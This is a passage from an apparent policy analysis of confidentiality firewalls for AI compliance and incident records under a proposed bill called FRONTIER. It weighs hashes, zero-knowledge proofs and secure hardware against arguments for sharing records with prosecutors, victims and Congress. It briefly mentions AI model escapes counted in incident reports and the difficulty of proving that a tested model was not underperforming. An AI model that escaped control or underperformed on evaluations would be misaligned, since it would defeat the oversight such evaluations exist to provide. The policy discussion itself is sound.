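The bill partly undoes this protection for the more thorough assessments of very large developers by requiring evaluators to keep the supporting materials. It could instead let evaluators keep a list of what they read and leave the documents with the developer. The developer might then alter a document after the visit, so evaluators would need a way to detect changes.

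A hash can show whether a file has changed since an evaluator recorded it. The hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. The evaluator records the hash, and the developer keeps the file. If investigators later get the file, they calculate the hash again and compare the two. The method takes little computing and is in everyday use, but it can't show that the original file was truthful.

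#### Custody by an evaluator

A private evaluator could hold the detailed file and send the agency only its conclusions. FOIA generally doesn't cover a private body's own papers, and an official who wanted them would have to request them from the evaluator, who might ask why. FRONTIER weakens this protection by letting the Under Secretary and the Attorney General demand the supporting materials. It would protect them better if it let the Under Secretary inspect them for safety purposes only and required the evaluator to tell the developer about every other request.

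#### Aggregated reporting

From 2028, FRONTIER would require the Under Secretary to send Congress and the President an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Aggregation conceals less when there are only a few companies. If two developers reported a total of seven escapes, the one that reported three would know that its competitor had reported four. The Under Secretary could avoid this by publishing a figure only when at least three companies contributed to it, but with only about five frontier developers, some useful figures would stay secret.

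#### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The developer would publish a hash-like commitment to the model's weights, which binds the developer to those weights without disclosing them. It would then run the agreed test and produce a proof that those weights gave the reported answers. The agency could check the proof without receiving the weights, so another agency could take only the result from it.

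Cryptographic proofs of how a model was run or trained are possible, but they still take far too long to produce for a frontier model. "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" (2024) reports that its system could prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proving 1,000 runs would take more than ten days on the same equipment, and frontier models are much larger. Proving how a model was trained is harder still. Kaizen, another 2024 system, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one step for a 300-billion-parameter model would take about 312 days.

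Secure hardware is closer to practical use. A chip can run a test in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement about which program and model it used. In 2025, researchers demonstrated safety tests this way on an open-weight Llama model. That October, however, other researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the secret keys from several such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. The developer often controls the server, so an agency would need to inspect it or use its own.

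Neither technique can show whether the test was any good. A proof could show that the model broke into only two of 20 practice networks, but not that this was the best it could do. For now, an agency could use hashes routinely and try secure hardware on narrow questions. Zero-knowledge proofs are still a research project for models of this size.

### The case against strong firewalls

A firewall that bars the reuse of compliance records also protects companies that broke the law. If an incident report revealed that managers had bribed a foreign official for access to a data center, a complete bar would stop the licensing authority from telling prosecutors. Prosecutors may be able to get the same facts from the company's emails, as supporters of a firewall can point out, but they have to suspect something before they can ask for the emails, and the report may be their only reason to.

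Agencies also need to warn each other. If thieves copied the flaw-finding model's weights, the FBI would want to find the thieves, and officials who protect hospitals would want a list of the flaws the model could exploit. An official who feared prosecution for sharing the report might wait for a lawyer's approval while the thieves used the model. This is the most urgent objection, but also the easiest to answer with a narrow exception.

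A firewall may deprive victims of evidence they can't replace. FRONTIER already gives evaluators broad immunity for harm from catastrophic risks in the models they assess. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost only money in such a disaster couldn't sue the evaluator. If a firewall also kept the developer's incident report out of court, the hospital might never learn that an engineer had warned her managers a week before the disaster.

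Lawmakers need records to check whether the agency did its job. In November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. The records covered 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. A firewall that kept such records from Congress could have hidden those approvals.

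The same danger would arise if an AI licensing authority approved a model after its own testers objected. The developer and the agency would both have a reason to call the file confidential. Annual totals wouldn't show which model the agency approved or what its testers wrote, so total secrecy could protect a negligent regulator more than it protects an honest engineer.

These objections justify sharing some records, but not giving every agency the whole file. For example, a warning about stolen weights doesn't have to include the engineer's visa status, and a committee can investigate an approval without users' names.

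### Exceptions and what they reopen

| Exception | What it allows | What it reopens | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | Immediate warnings to agencies that can prevent deaths, serious injuries or an attack | Officials may stretch "imminent" and keep the record afterwards | Share only what the warning needs; give written reasons within 24 hours; delete the copy when the danger ends |
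| A judge's order for a serious crime | Access to a particular record | Developers and employees may again fear prosecutors | A short list of crimes, no bulk requests, and proof that other sources won't do |
| Lies to the licensing authority | Use of a file to prove a deliberate false statement | Officials may treat an honest mistake as a lie | Only deliberate, important falsehoods |
| Claims by victims | Access to facts about an injury under a court's confidentiality order | Competitors or other claimants may learn secrets | Only the incident in the case, with names and training methods removed |
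| Legislative oversight | Committee access to approvals, refusals and the reasons for them | Members may leak or publish records | Closed sessions for secrets; no personal data unless the inquiry depends on it |

FRONTIER describes an imminent risk as "present or impending", which could cover harm that is minutes or months away. An exception for sharing records could instead require a specific threat that will probably cause harm before officials could get a court order. The recipient should be able to use the record only to stop that threat. Otherwise, a warning sent to protect a hospital could be used as evidence in a tax case a year later.

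Requiring a judge's order is slower, but it takes the decision away from the agency that wants the record. Judges usually hear only the government's side in such requests, so the law could provide for a lawyer to argue for confidentiality. The law should also require a separate application for each incident. A single order covering every report that mentions a foreign employee would repeat the problem with ICE's bulk request to the IRS.

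In the hospital case, if the user's conversations pointed to another attack, the intelligence agency could see the relevant parts immediately but couldn't keep them for general research. The immigration officer would get nothing if the law's list of serious crimes left out immigration offenses. Antitrust prosecutors could ask a judge for the passage about the competitor if price fixing was on the list; otherwise they would have to find the deal through an ordinary investigation.

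Each exception also weakens the developer's incentive to report. In the earlier example, with a firewall against other agencies, the developer gained $2 million on average by disclosing a flaw. That gain would disappear if exceptions raised the chance of reuse by 2 percentage points, and if they raised it by 3, the developer would be $1 million better off staying silent. A legislature could replace these invented figures with real ones by requiring every agency to publish how often it used each exception and how many people's records it obtained.
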